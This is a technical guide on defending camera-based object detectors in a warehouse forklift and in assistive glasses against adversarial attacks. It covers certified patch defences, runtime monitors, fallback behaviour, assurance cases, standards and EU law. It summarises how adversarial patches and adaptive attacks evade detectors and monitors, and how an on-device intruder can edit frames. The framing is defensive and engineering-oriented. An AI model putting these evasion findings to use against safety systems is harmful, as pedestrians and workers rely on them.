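*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) offers a guarantee that applies to patches. It draws k evenly spaced vertical lines and k horizontal lines across the image. For each line, it covers one side and runs the detector, then covers the other side and runs it again. If a line separates the whole patch from a recognisable part of the person, one of these images contains that part and none of the patch. It then combines the results with those from the original image and merges duplicates.

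An attacker may try to use the merging step to remove a correct box. ObjectSeeker discards a box from a covered image only if a box of the same class from the original image contains more than a fraction τ of it. Let G be the true box and B a box found in an image without the patch. The final output is certain to cover more than a fraction T of the object if

$$\frac{\tau\,|B|-|B\setminus G|}{|G|}>T$$

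The vertical bars denote area, and B∖G is the part of B outside the true box. If B covers half the person and stays within the true box, then with τ = 0.6 the output must cover more than 30% of the person, whatever the patch looks like. To certify an object, the tester checks this condition for every allowed patch position.

The guarantee applies to one patch of a stated size and shape, in a stated set of positions. It ensures a box of the correct class that covers part of the object, but the box may be inaccurate and phantom objects can still appear. If a box covered only 30% of a pedestrian's height, the glasses would estimate a distance of 10 metres instead of the actual 3. The guarantee also applies only to labelled test images, because the device doesn't have the true boxes for a new street.

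Xiang and colleagues considered patches such as squares covering 1 or 2% of the image. In a 640 by 640 image, a 1% square is 64 pixels wide. With the camera from the earlier examples, a print 21 centimetres wide covers about 1% of the image at 2 metres and four times that area at 1 metre. A certificate for 1% therefore stops applying once the wearer is closer than about 2 metres.

ObjectSeeker reports certifying two to six times as many objects as the earlier DetectorGuard, while losing about 1% accuracy on clean images. DetectorGuard could certify only about 10% of COCO objects against a patch covering 1% of the image, even when the patch was far from the object. A certified defense doesn't always have the best average result. In Zheng and colleagues' test of YOLOv3 with one T-SEA patch, ObjectSeeker scored 69.2 AP50, while NutNet, which offers no guarantee, scored 87.4.

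With k lines in each direction, ObjectSeeker needs 4k + 1 detector passes. At k = 30, as in that benchmark, this is 121 passes, or 1.7 seconds at 14 milliseconds each. Using three lines in each direction reduces this to 13 passes and 182 milliseconds, but the lines are then 160 pixels apart and less likely to separate a patch from a recognisable part of the person.

The method works with any detector, including RT-DETR in principle, but Xiang and colleagues evaluated it with YOLOR and with Mask R-CNN on a Swin transformer backbone. A certificate for a floating-point model doesn't apply to an 8-bit engine, because the engine may miss different objects in the covered images. The tester can certify the engine by using the engine's outputs in the calculation.

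### The cost of each defence

The table assumes a detector that takes 14 milliseconds per frame and processes copies one after another. The filter times come from the benchmark and would probably be longer on an edge board.

| Defence | Evidence on DETR-style detectors | Estimated time per frame | What it can protect against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, including PBCAT | DN-DETR | 14 ms | Small pixel changes and patches, without a guarantee |
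| SAC | DETR-type detector in the benchmark | 58 ms | Familiar patches; adaptive attacks bypass it |
| NutNet | DETR-type detector in the benchmark | 85 ms | Many patches; less reliable under adaptive attack |
| PAD | DETR-type detector in the benchmark | About 30 s | Many patches, but it may cover people |
| Median smoothing, 100 copies | None in the work discussed here | 1.4 s | Every pixel change within a very small limit |
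| ObjectSeeker, 30 lines each way | None; tested with a transformer backbone | 1.7 s | One hiding patch of a stated size |

Only adversarial training leaves the frame rate unchanged, but the slower methods may still be useful on recorded video. For example, the warehouse could run ObjectSeeker overnight to look for people the live detector missed, although this would be too late to stop a truck.

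### Choosing a defence

A defence that reduces missed warnings during attacks may increase them the rest of the time. Let g be the reduction under attack, c the increase without an attack, and a the share of encounters under attack. The defence prevents more misses than it causes if

$$a\,g>(1-a)\,c,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad a>\frac{c}{c+g}$$

If a filter lowers the failure rate under attack from 84% to 20% but raises the rate without an attack by one percentage point, it reduces failures overall only when attacks affect more than 1.5% of encounters. That is more than most wearers are likely to face. If the filter adds only 0.1 points, the threshold falls to about 0.16%.

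AP50 can stand in for the missed-warning rate in a rough comparison. The robust-backbone training for DN-DETR lowers AP50 by 12.8 points on clean images and raises it by 27.5 under attack, so it improves the average only if attacks affect more than about a third of encounters. For PBCAT on Faster R-CNN, that threshold is about 2%, based on the Inria figures. The team should repeat the calculation with its own missed-warning rates and give more weight to attacks that cause worse injuries than ordinary misses do.

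The threat and the time left per frame then narrow the choice:

- If the attacker can change the video data, authenticate the camera link first. Adversarial training at 4/255 costs too much clean accuracy to replace that protection.

- If the threat is a printed patch and the device has no spare time, use adversarial training with patches and whole-image perturbations. Release the new detector only if its ordinary miss rate stays within the limit.

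- If the device can spare tens of milliseconds per frame, consider a small filter as well. Keep the detections from the original image, and check that both detector passes and the tracker still meet the deadline.

- If the answer can wait for seconds, consider ObjectSeeker for a single patch of known maximum size. Median smoothing is suitable only for very small pixel changes.

*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) describes an attack that needs only the detector's scores, and reports that the attack suppressed detections in 77.5% of cases under the paper's own test rules. The patches had a median area of 8.3%, so a certificate for a 1 or 2% patch might not cover them. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* that no single defence for image classifiers covers every threat.

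### Reporting the gain

A relative improvement can make a weak defence look strong. PBCAT raised DN-DETR's AP50 against patterned clothing from 0.3 to 16.8, a 56-fold increase, but the detector still performed badly. The report should give the miss rates with and without the defence, under attack and on ordinary scenes, using the same threshold and tracker. It should also include results for a control patch, as in the physical test plan.

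A defense should be judged by its worst result as well as its average, because an attacker can choose the strongest attack. On the DETR-type detector, SAC averages 46.3 across attacks, but its worst result is 20.6. Mask accuracy is also a poor measure of protection. NAPGuard located patches most accurately in the benchmark, but NutNet was better at stopping attacks.

The main result should come from an attack adapted to the complete defence and run on the deployed engine. For the glasses, a useful report might read: "With a 21-centimetre adaptive patch, the defended device missed 30 of 100 warnings, compared with 84 without the defence. With no patch, it missed 10 of 1,000, compared with 9. The slowest 1% of frames took at least 32 milliseconds, compared with 31." These numbers are invented, but a buyer would need real measurements of each kind to judge whether the defence is worth having.

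## Monitoring in operation and falling back safely

Even a hardened detector will miss some people, and on a real street there are no labels to show which ones. A runtime monitor is software that checks for indirect signs of failure while the device runs, such as a person who is detected in one frame but not in the next. If the signs are strong enough, the device switches to a fallback, a safer behaviour that doesn't rely on the suspect output.

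| Check | What it can reveal | What passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency between frames | Objects that vanish, jump or change class | A person hidden from the first frame; small, steady shifts |
| Second sensor | Hidden or invented solid objects, wrong distances, a frozen picture | Obstacles that neither sensor registers; attacks on both |
| Image statistics | Noise-like pixel changes, some patches | Changes optimised to look statistically normal |
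| Confidence pattern | Scenes the model handles badly | One hidden person among confidently detected objects |
| Lens and exposure | Tape, grease, stickers, dazzling light | Patches in the scene, altered video data |
| Frame timing and track counts | Floods of boxes, overload, stalled video | Wrong answers that arrive on time |
| Power and load | A detector kept awake, overheating | Most attacks on a detector whose computation is constant |

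### Objects that vanish or move strangely

When a person walks out of view, their bounding box usually shrinks or reaches the edge of the picture first, whereas an adversarial patch that starts working at 8 metres makes a full-sized box disappear. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to detect possible attacks. It predicts where each tracked object should be. If an object vanishes abruptly and stays missing for a set number of frames, AdROD runs up to ten randomly varied detectors to recover it.

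They tested this with a YOLO detector and a printed patch on a stop sign. With a wait of one frame, the patch still succeeded in 3.3% of frames, but almost every momentary miss set off the alarm. The patch succeeded in 5.8% of frames with a wait of three frames, which they chose, and in 7.9% with a wait of five. On a Jetson AGX Xavier, the system ran at 68.7 FPS normally and averaged 13.9 FPS under attack.

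The alarm works only if the detector has found the object at least once. *AdvSerial* (2026) describes a physical attack on pedestrian detectors mounted on fixed infrastructure, and tests it against a 3D detector that combines successive frames. That detector filtered out older patches because their effect varied from frame to frame. The new attack suppressed detection of the person so consistently that no query started to track them. If a worker enters the warehouse zone wearing such a pattern, the alarm won't go off because there is no existing track for the detector to lose.

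Detecting fake objects requires a different check, which AdROD doesn't provide. For lidar, *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) reports catching over 98% of fake vehicles injected into single frames, but a much lower share of fake pedestrians and cyclists.

Detection rates can also fall sharply once the attacker knows about the monitor. *FlyTrap* (2025) tested three monitors against a patterned umbrella that shrinks the box around the person a drone is following, so the drone flies closer. PercepGuard checks whether a box moves as its class should, VOGUES compares the tracker with a second detector and a model of human poses, and VisionGuard looks for abrupt changes in the drone's own motion. In simulation, VisionGuard missed the attack at every alarm threshold tested, even those at which normal tracking set off the alarm.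 The table shows how often the other two raised an alarm, averaged over four trackers.

| Monitor | Normal tracking | Ordinary umbrella | Attack | Attack adapted to the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard | 0.7% | not given | 60.7% | 2.8% |
| VOGUES | 3.7% | 66.3% | 88.8% | 52.4% |

An ordinary umbrella triggered VOGUES more often than the adapted attack did, so an alarm threshold high enough to ignore umbrellas would probably miss most of those attacks. PercepGuard also often misses small errors. In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024), it flagged only 4 of 400 scenes in which the attack shifted boxes slightly.

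### Asking a second sensor

Checks that rely only on the video can fail completely if an attacker controls the video. *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems* (2026) assumes an intruder on the edge device who runs their own detector to locate the target in each frame, then edits that region before the frame reaches the real detector. If the edits are consistent across frames, no object disappears suddenly. A depth sensor or radar still registers a solid object, provided the intruder can't change its data too.

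Merging the sensors into one model is not enough. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that attacks on the camera substantially degrade a merged system's detection and depth estimates, while attacks on the radar do less harm. It proposes comparing the two sensors and using their disagreement as a warning signal. For distances, a simple measure is

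$$r=\frac{|Z_{\text{camera}}-Z_{\text{depth}}|}{Z_{\text{depth}}}$$

In the earlier example, an attack shortened a person's box so that the estimated distance rose from 3 to 5.1 metres. With a depth sensor reading of 3 metres, r is 0.7. A child 1.2 metres tall at the same distance gives a camera estimate of 4.25 metres, because the formula uses a height of 1.7 metres. That makes r 0.42, so a threshold of 0.3 would wrongly flag the child as an attack. To avoid this problem, the glasses can base the warning on the nearer of the two distances, without deciding which sensor is wrong.

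A depth sensor can also trigger a plain "obstacle" warning when the detector reports nothing. The sensor needs its own tests because glass doors and strong sunlight can make optical depth sensors fail, and metal shelving can clutter a radar signal.

An inertial sensor can detect frozen video, although it can't detect obstacles. If the gyroscope registers a turn of the wearer's head but the picture doesn't change, the video is stale. The warehouse camera is fixed, so the system has to check frame numbers and capture times instead.

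### Image statistics and power on a Jetson AGX Orin

In *Multi-Layer Adversarial Detection for Ship Segmentation on NVIDIA Jetson Orin* (2026), Bouhlal and Brust compared three sources of evidence on one board. Their model marks the pixels that belong to ships in satellite images, so it is not an object detector. They altered 10,000 images with each of several methods, including FGSM with a budget of about 5/255 and PGD with about 26/255, and alternated clean and altered images so that heating would affect both equally.

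For every image, they recorded the model's output probabilities and running times, the board's load, temperature and power, and image statistics such as texture and frequency content. They trained a separate classifier for each attack and each source of evidence, then tested it on about 3,000 clean and 3,000 altered images.

| Evidence | FGSM images caught | Clean images flagged | PGD images caught | Clean images flagged |
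|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image statistics | 99.8% | 0.5% | 100% | 0.2% |
| Model outputs and running times | 58% | 24% | 94% | 25% |
| Load, temperature and power | 48% | 49% | 47% | 48% |

The hardware readings detected attacks no better than chance. Bouhlal and Brust suggest that background activity may have masked any small effect, because their tool measures the whole board. One earlier study they cite detected up to 99% of attacks from cache misses, but another found no reliable pattern in processor counters. RT-DETR does the same amount of work on every frame, so there is little reason to expect its power consumption to reveal that an attack has hidden a person from the detector.

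The near-perfect image results are less useful than they look because each classifier was tested on the same attack it had trained on, and no attack was designed to evade it. The image features also included file size, which a live frame doesn't have. The paper's sample log shows 16 gigabytes of memory and six processor cores, but the board the paper describes has 64 gigabytes and 12 cores, so the log may come from another machine.

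### Confidence patterns

A DETR-style detector offers one further signal. Park, Sobolewski and Azizan (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers*, show that training favours one query with a realistic confidence for each object and pushes the rest towards zero. When the model is unsure, the gap narrows. They score an image by

$$C=\text{mean confidence of reported boxes}-\lambda\cdot\text{mean confidence of the rest}$$

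with λ usually between 5 and 10. Across four detectors, the score's correlation with actual accuracy was 0.59 to 0.66 on COCO but only 0.28 to 0.35 on foggy street scenes, where it explains about a tenth of the variation. An attack that hides one cyclist and leaves five cars alone would barely change either average.

A team should compare any monitor with one that raises the same number of alarms at random. In one test in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), two standard classifiers did no better than the random monitor.

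An unusual picture can also be harmless. Lin and Dutta (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, therefore predict where vehicles and obstacles will be and raise an alarm if the predictions show a collision. The forklift could give more weight to a lost track 5 metres away than to one 15 metres away. But these predictions need a starting position, so they don't help with a person the detector never found.

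### Lens, timing and track counts

Covering the lens is the most likely form of sabotage in the warehouse and among the easiest to detect. The fixed camera can check for painted markers around the crossing, which should always be visible. The glasses can look for blots that stay in the same place in the image while the scene moves. Both can count overexposed pixels. Steam, rain and dark corridors will cause false alarms, so the thresholds should be set using ordinary footage from the places where people use each device.

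Timing needs its own check because a late output can still look correct. In *When Correct Outputs Aren't Enough*, Swami (2026) shows this on a Jetson Orin Nano Super whose processor is also running other work. Swami proposes accepting a system only if its outputs are stable and its slowest frames stay within a time limit.

*TrackShield* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) monitors the tracker by counting tracks, new boxes and matches. It doesn't use timing as a trigger because timing would need retuning for each device and would react to heat or competing programs. A sustained alarm requires unusual counts in three of the last five frames. On an AGX Orin with a YOLOX detector, an attack made every frame take longer than 50 milliseconds, and TrackShield cut the share of late frames to 0.7%.

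The drawback of that speed is that TrackShield deletes every new track, real or phantom, during a sustained alarm. In the main timing test it left an average of 1.8 tracks, compared with 20.5 in the same scene without an attack. A person who stepped into the warehouse zone during the alarm would get no track, even if the pipeline ran on time. The truck should therefore slow down for as long as the alarm lasts. It should also slow down whenever frames are late, whatever the cause.

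### The cost of false alarms

A monitor that wrongly flags one frame in a thousand sounds accurate. At 30 frames per second, it produces

$$30\times 3600\times 0.001=108$$

false alarms an hour. At the 0.5% measured for FGSM on the Orin, there would be about 500.

The usual remedy is persistence, which means acting only after n flagged frames in a row. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur about once a year of continuous operation. But low sun or a reflective jacket affects many successive frames. Suppose that each falsely flagged frame has a 90% chance of being followed by another. The 108 flagged frames then form about 10.8 runs with an average length of ten, and the number of runs that last at least n frames is

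$$N(n)=10.8\times 0.9^{\,n-1}\ \text{per hour}$$

| Frames required | False alarms per hour, independent | False alarms per hour, clustered | Delay after the first flag | Forklift travel at 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 10.8 | none | none |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 8.7 | 0.07 s | 0.2 m |
| 10 | practically none | 4.2 | 0.3 s | 0.9 m |
| 44 | practically none | 0.12 | 1.4 s | 4.3 m |

Limiting false alarms to one per eight-hour shift requires waiting 44 frames in the clustered case, and the truck travels almost its whole stopping distance before it reacts. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) suggested counting only attacks that outlast the tracker's memory. With a memory of 30 frames, this adds a one-second delay.

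Waiting for several flags in a row can also hide a real attack. If the monitor has a 60% chance of flagging each attacked frame, independently of the others, it takes about nine frames on average to get three flags in a row. Teams should measure how long runs of false flags last over days of ordinary video, because the false-flag rate per frame doesn't determine their length.

### The forklift slows down first

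The forklift doesn't have to choose between ignoring an alarm and stopping. At 3 metres per second it needs 4.5 metres to stop. At 1 metre per second, with the same half-second delay and the same brakes, it needs

$$1\times 0.5+\frac{1^2}{2\times 1.5}\approx 0.8\ \text{metres}$$

So three flagged frames could slow the truck gently, and a longer run of them could stop it. If each of the 8.7 false alarms per hour held the truck at 1 metre per second for ten seconds, the truck would lose about a minute of driving per hour, plus the time to brake and speed up. A warehouse may accept that delay but is unlikely to accept 8.7 full stops an hour, which could also shift loads.

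The truck's controller should allow full speed only while it keeps receiving fresh, authenticated "clear" messages from the camera, and should slow the truck if none arrives for, say, 100 milliseconds. The truck then slows whether the camera's software crashes, its cable is cut or its processor is overloaded. The timer should run in the controller, because a timer in the camera could fail along with the camera. The controller should restore full speed only after several seconds of good frames, or the truck will surge and brake repeatedly.

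### Glasses that admit they are unsure

The glasses can't slow the wearer or safely tell them to stop, so they can only report that their warnings are unreliable and leave the decision to the wearer. At 8.7 false alarms an hour, that message would come about every seven minutes, usually with no obstacle nearby. The wearer would soon learn to ignore it.

One answer is for the glasses to vibrate briefly after three flagged frames, in a way distinct from the obstacle warning, and to speak only after two seconds. In the clustered example, this would cause a false spoken alert about once in 50 hours. The wearer walks 2.4 metres in those two seconds, so the vibration is needed too. The spoken message should name a cause the wearer can act on, such as "camera covered" or "too dark", and the glasses should announce each change of state only once.

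The opposite danger is that the wearer trusts the glasses too much and uses the cane less carefully or stops protecting their head. The glasses, including any vision-language model in them, should never announce that a path is clear. A quiet pulse every few seconds can show that the detector is running, so that the wearer doesn't mistake a stopped detector's silence for safety. Some people will find the pulse irritating or stop noticing it, so it also helps to let the wearer check the detector's status on request.

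Only trials with blind users can settle these choices. The team should compare walking speed and cane use with and without the glasses, on the first day and after a month. It should also trigger the unsure signal on a safe course and count how many people respond. If fewer respond after a month, the signal is probably too frequent.

### Attacks that aim for the fallback

An attacker's goal may be simply to trigger the fallback. The San Francisco protesters who put cones on driverless taxis only needed the cars to stop. A worker can flash a lamp at the camera until the trucks slow to a crawl and a manager switches the system off. A stalker can trigger low-confidence warnings on someone's glasses every day until the wearer ignores them or leaves the glasses at home.

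A monitor that mutes itself after too many alarms makes this worse, because an attacker can set off alarms until it goes silent and then attack. AdROD shuts down its extra detectors and issues a warning if they fail to recover a missing object for some time. A forklift that receives this warning should stay slow. Monitors that learn what is normal have a related weakness. TrackShield excludes clearly anomalous frames from its baseline, but an attacker who increases the number of phantoms slowly enough might still shift it.

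No design can rule out this attack, because the system has to report when its camera can't see. The fallback should therefore cause only tolerable disruption and be limited to the affected crossing. If alarms repeat at the same place and time, someone should inspect the lens. Only an authorised person should be able to override the fallback, and each override should be time-limited and recorded.

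### What to record

An investigator needs a log of the engine version, the boxes and scores, the frame times, the monitor's readings and the action taken. At half a kilobyte per frame and 30 frames per second, the log grows by 54 megabytes an hour. An investigator can use it to establish that a person's box vanished, but not why.

Finding the cause of a failure requires saved images, preferably the exact input to the detector. Lossy compression can erase a small pixel perturbation, so ordinary video may not reproduce the failure. Ten seconds of uncompressed 640 by 640 frames take up about 370 megabytes. Saving only two uncompressed frames per second reduces that to about 25 megabytes, and compressed video can cover the time between those frames.

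The device can hold the last ten seconds of recording in memory and save them only after an alarm, a hard knock or a request from the wearer. The wearer needs to be able to request a save because an attack that the monitor misses raises no alarm. Attackers can also set off false alarms to overwrite the evidence, so the device should reserve space for recordings the wearer has asked it to keep.

On body-worn cameras, these recordings capture bystanders, the inside of homes, bank cards and medical appointments. A blind wearer may not know who or what is in view. Encrypting each clip, deleting it after a few days and uploading it only with the wearer's consent all limit the harm. Blurring faces also helps, but it can destroy a patch or alter the detector's output, so investigators may need restricted access to the original. Privacy is easier to protect with the warehouse camera because its view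 is fixed and can exclude break areas, though workers still need to know what it records and who can watch the recordings.

### From a field failure to an update

If a wearer reports walking into a sign, the team should first replay the saved input on the same engine and type of chip. If the detector misses the sign again, the cause lies in the picture or the model. If it doesn't, the team should check for timing problems, memory errors and tampering. Until there is a fix, the manufacturer can warn users or make the fallback more cautious.

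The team then adds the failed scene to the permanent test set, along with new recordings of similar signs at other distances and in other light. Retraining on that clip alone might fix only that clip, so the team should keep some of the new recordings out of training. The revised engine has to pass the acceptance, attack and timing tests again, and the monitor needs new thresholds because the new model's confidence scores will differ.

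A signed update can go to a small group of devices first. This will catch software crashes and a surge in false alarms, but not rare missed detections. If 100 devices run for ten hours each without a reported collision, the true rate could still be as high as three per thousand hours at 95% confidence, even if users report every collision. The repeated approaches to similar signs are much better evidence of whether the update fixed the original failure.

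## Building the assurance case and meeting standards and law

A device can pass every test described so far and still not be safe enough, because the tests may omit something that matters at a particular crossing. An assurance case is a written argument that a system is acceptably safe or secure in a stated use. It consists of claims about the system, evidence such as test results, and an explanation of why the evidence supports the claims. A reviewer can then challenge a specific step in the argument instead of trusting the test reports as a whole.

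### A short case for the forklift camera

Suppose the warehouse adds a radar that covers the same zone as the camera. The truck's controller allows full speed only while both sensors report that the zone is clear. The numbers below are illustrative, and a real team would derive its own from the site and its accident risks.

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A truck crosses at 3 metres per second while a person is in the marked zone |
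| Main claim | The risk of this is acceptably low, even if someone in the warehouse tries to fool the camera |
| Safety requirement | The truck gets the signal to slow down while it is at least 4.5 metres from the person; in ordinary use, this fails in fewer than 0.1% of approaches |
| Assumed attacker | Has a copy of the model and can wear or put up prints of up to 30 by 30 centimetres, but can't open either sensor or reach their network |
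| Robustness requirement | With any such print, the signal fails in fewer than 1% of approaches |
| Argument | The radar detects people whom the camera misses, and a printed pattern has no effect on it |
| Evidence | 3,000 ordinary approaches without a failure, and 300 without a failure for each of the five strongest prints the testers could make |
| Remaining doubt | Steam or a stack of pallets could hide a person from both sensors; nobody has tested larger patterns, such as clothing |

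At one minute per approach, the ordinary trials take 50 hours and the attack trials 25.

The robustness requirement covers the camera and radar together because the detector alone would almost certainly fail it, even after training against patches.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) adds "defeaters", specific reasons to doubt a claim, to such a case and then rebuts them. One defeater for the forklift case is that many radars filter out stationary objects as background, so they might miss a worker who stands still. The team could rebut this by testing with people standing still, or by keeping the truck slow until the person has visibly left the zone. If the team can do neither, it has to narrow the main claim or find another sensor.

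### Using AMLAS for the detector

The argument about the detector needs more detail than the table gives. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides reusable patterns for the argument and a process for producing the evidence. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a pedestrian detector in an emergency braking system. It lists six stages and 34 pieces of safety evidence, and presents the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that links each claim to its support.

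AMLAS is a safety method, so a team that also has to deal with attackers should extend each stage. The last column suggests how.

| AMLAS stage | For the forklift detector | Addition for attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Define the detector's role, the crossing and the safety requirement it supports | List the parts of the pipeline an attacker could reach |
| 2. Requirements | Specify which people it must detect, where and how soon | Specify the size and position of patterns and what the attacker knows |
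| 3. Data | Show that the images cover the site's clothing, postures and lighting | Record who could alter images or labels |
| 4. Model learning | Explain the choice of model and training method | Record where any public weights came from |
| 5. Verification | Test on data the developers have not used | Make new attacks against the final detector |
| 6. Deployment | Test the engine together with the tracker, radar and truck | Try to tamper with the device and to trigger or disable the fallback |

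The requirements stage has to turn "slow the truck in time" into a number for the detector. For the camera and radar together,

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{camera misses})\times P(\text{radar misses}\mid\text{camera misses})$$

If the radar misses 5% of the people the camera misses, the camera can miss up to 2% of all people and the system still meets the 0.1% requirement. The 5% must be measured on cases in which the camera failed, because a radar that misses 1% of all people could miss far more of those standing behind pallets, whom the camera is also likely to miss.

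During an attack on the camera, the system relies almost entirely on the radar to meet the requirement. If a pattern makes the camera miss 84% of approaches, as in the earlier example, the radar can miss only 1.2% of the people the camera misses if the system is to stay within its 1% limit. Halving the camera's miss rate would raise that figure to 2.4%, so hardening the detector still helps, but the radar needs at least as much testing as the camera.

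### What 3,000 successful trials show

If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 0.1%, that gives

$$0.999^{3000}\approx 0.0497$$

A system that fails more than 0.1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 trials, so passing them all supports a failure rate below 0.1% at 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, n trials without a failure support a rate below 3/n at that confidence. If one trial fails, the team needs about 4,700 trials in total to support the same limit, and if two fail, it needs about 6,300. If the team changes the detector after a failure, it has to start counting again, because the earlier trials tested a different system.

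Trials are rarely independent. Suppose 30 workers each cross 100 times. One worker's crossings resemble each other, since the person has the same height, jacket and way of walking. If m is the number of trials per worker and ρ is the correlation between them, the effective number of trials is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With ρ = 0.1, the 3,000 trials are equivalent to about 275 independent ones, so they support only the claim that the failure rate is below 1.1%. Adding workers would lower this bound much more than adding crossings per worker.

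The result also applies only to the mix of conditions in the sample. If 60 of the 3,000 approaches took place in steam, those 60 alone support only a failure rate below 5% in steam. A warehouse that later installs a washing station could therefore have a failure rate much higher than 0.1% without contradicting the test.

Even a perfectly representative sample would not cover an attack. Trials estimate the average failure rate over ordinary scenes x from a distribution D, whereas an attacker picks the action a that does the most damage:

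$$\Pr_{x\sim D}[\text{miss}]<0.1\%\quad\text{does not limit}\quad\max_{a\in A}\;\Pr_{x\sim D}[\text{miss}\mid a]$$

Suppose one printed pattern in a million hides a person from the detector. A tester who tries 3,000 random patterns has a 99.7% chance of missing all the harmful ones. An attacker can use the model's gradients to guide the search and may find one in a few hours. Testing more random patterns would barely improve the tester's chances.

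### What can support a claim about attacks

The team can start by limiting the claim to a defined attacker, as the forklift case does. Each limit needs its own evidence. For example, the assumption that nobody can alter the video depends on the authenticated link between camera and processor. The claim doesn't hold if an attacker brings a print larger than the claim allows, but the buyer knows this in advance.

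A certified defence offers the strongest evidence within such limits because it covers every allowed patch. Each certificate applies to only one image, but random sampling can extend the claim. If the team picks 300 ordinary approaches at random and can certify a timely detection in all of them, it can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of similar approaches are vulnerable to any patch of the stated size. The sample only has to cover ordinary variation between scenes, because the certificates already account for the attacker. The claim holds only if the device runs the certified method, including all its extra detector passes.

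Without a certificate, the best available evidence is a serious attempt by an independent red team to break the system. The team should have the model, the device and a description of the defences, and it should report how many days and how much computing it used. A finding such as "two specialists found no working print in 20 days" is useful, but it can't be converted into a failure rate.

Comparing the findings of two red teams that worked separately can give a rough estimate of how many weaknesses both missed. If one finds eight weaknesses, the other finds six, and four are the same, the standard estimate of the total is 8 × 6 / 4 = 12. Together they have found ten, so about two remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones.

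The claim depends less on any of this if there is a fallback that doesn't rely on the detector. The radar continues to work even if an attacker finds a pattern that always fools the detector, and a permanent low speed limit at the crossing would shorten the stopping distance without any sensor. The glasses have no equally strong fallback. Their maker can add a depth sensor and tell wearers to keep using a cane, but should claim only that the glasses warn of some obstacles a cane would miss.

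### Five technical standards and guides

None of the five documents below sets a minimum robustness score. They mainly describe what a team should consider, test and record.

**ISO 21448** (2022) covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns harm that road vehicles cause when nothing has broken, for example when a working detector misses a pedestrian in fog. Engineers look for conditions that trigger such harm and try to reduce both known and unknown dangerous scenarios. The standard does not cover deliberate attacks, which carmakers address under a separate cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434.

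**ISO/PAS 8800** (2024) covers AI in road vehicles. It extends the safety process to choosing data, training and testing models, monitoring them in use, and building the assurance argument. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard.

**UL 4600** is a US standard for autonomous products, written mainly for driverless vehicles. It requires a safety case and independent assessment, and lists topics the case must address, but it leaves the manufacturer to justify its own acceptance criteria.

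Neither ISO document applies directly to a warehouse truck, and UL 4600 fits a driverless truck better than one with a driver. A forklift team can still borrow their methods.

**NIST AI 100-2**, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goal, access and knowledge, and discusses the limits of known defences. A team can use it to check its threat list for gaps and to describe attacks in terms a reviewer will recognise. It is a taxonomy with no product requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it.

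**ETSI EN 304 223**, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), comes closest to a security checklist for AI, with 13 principles covering design through disposal. Developers and operators must design their systems to withstand adversarial attacks and rerun evaluations on released models they intend to use, which would include public detector weights. Developers must also publish cryptographic hashes of model components they supply to others, so recipients can check that the files are authentic.

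ETSI recommends, but does not require, independent security testers and retesting after a major update. The standard is also useful for detectors because it covers weaknesses that can't be fixed. Developers must report these threats to the operator, who must inform the users. The maker of the glasses would have to explain in an accessible form that a printed pattern can hide an obstacle. The standard is voluntary unless a contract or law makes it binding.

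### Which EU laws apply in December 2026

The legal duties depend on the product that contains the detector, so a transformer and a convolutional network in the same camera fall under the same rules.

| Product | Main rules in December 2026 | Still to come |
|---|---|---|
| Forklift camera | Machinery Directive; Cyber Resilience Act reporting duties; radio-equipment security rules if it connects to the internet wirelessly | Machinery Regulation on 20 January 2027; full Cyber Resilience Act on 11 December 2027; AI requirements in machinery law by 2 August 2028 |
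| Glasses sold as consumer electronics | Radio-equipment security rules; general product safety law; Cyber Resilience Act reporting duties | Full Cyber Resilience Act on 11 December 2027 |
| Glasses sold as a medical device | Medical Devices Regulation | AI Act's Article 15 on 2 August 2028, if the device is high-risk |
| Detector that serves as a safety component in managing road traffic | Cyber Resilience Act reporting duties; radio-equipment security rules if it connects to the internet wirelessly | AI Act's Article 15 on 2 December 2027; full Cyber Resilience Act on 11 December 2027 |
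| Detector in a car | Vehicle type-approval rules | AI requirements in future vehicle rules |

If a manufacturer intends its glasses to compensate for a disability, the glasses may legally be a medical device, so the manufacturer has to determine whether they are before planning anything else.

### The AI Act and its postponed dates

The European Commission's *Article 15*, part of the AI Act, requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but sets no threshold for any of them. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against adversarial examples and poisoned training data. They can use backup or fail-safe plans to achieve robustness, and they must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use.

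*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Article 15 of the AI Act to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety legislation. No provider therefore has to meet Article 15 in December 2026. The regulation also stopped Article 15 from applying directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

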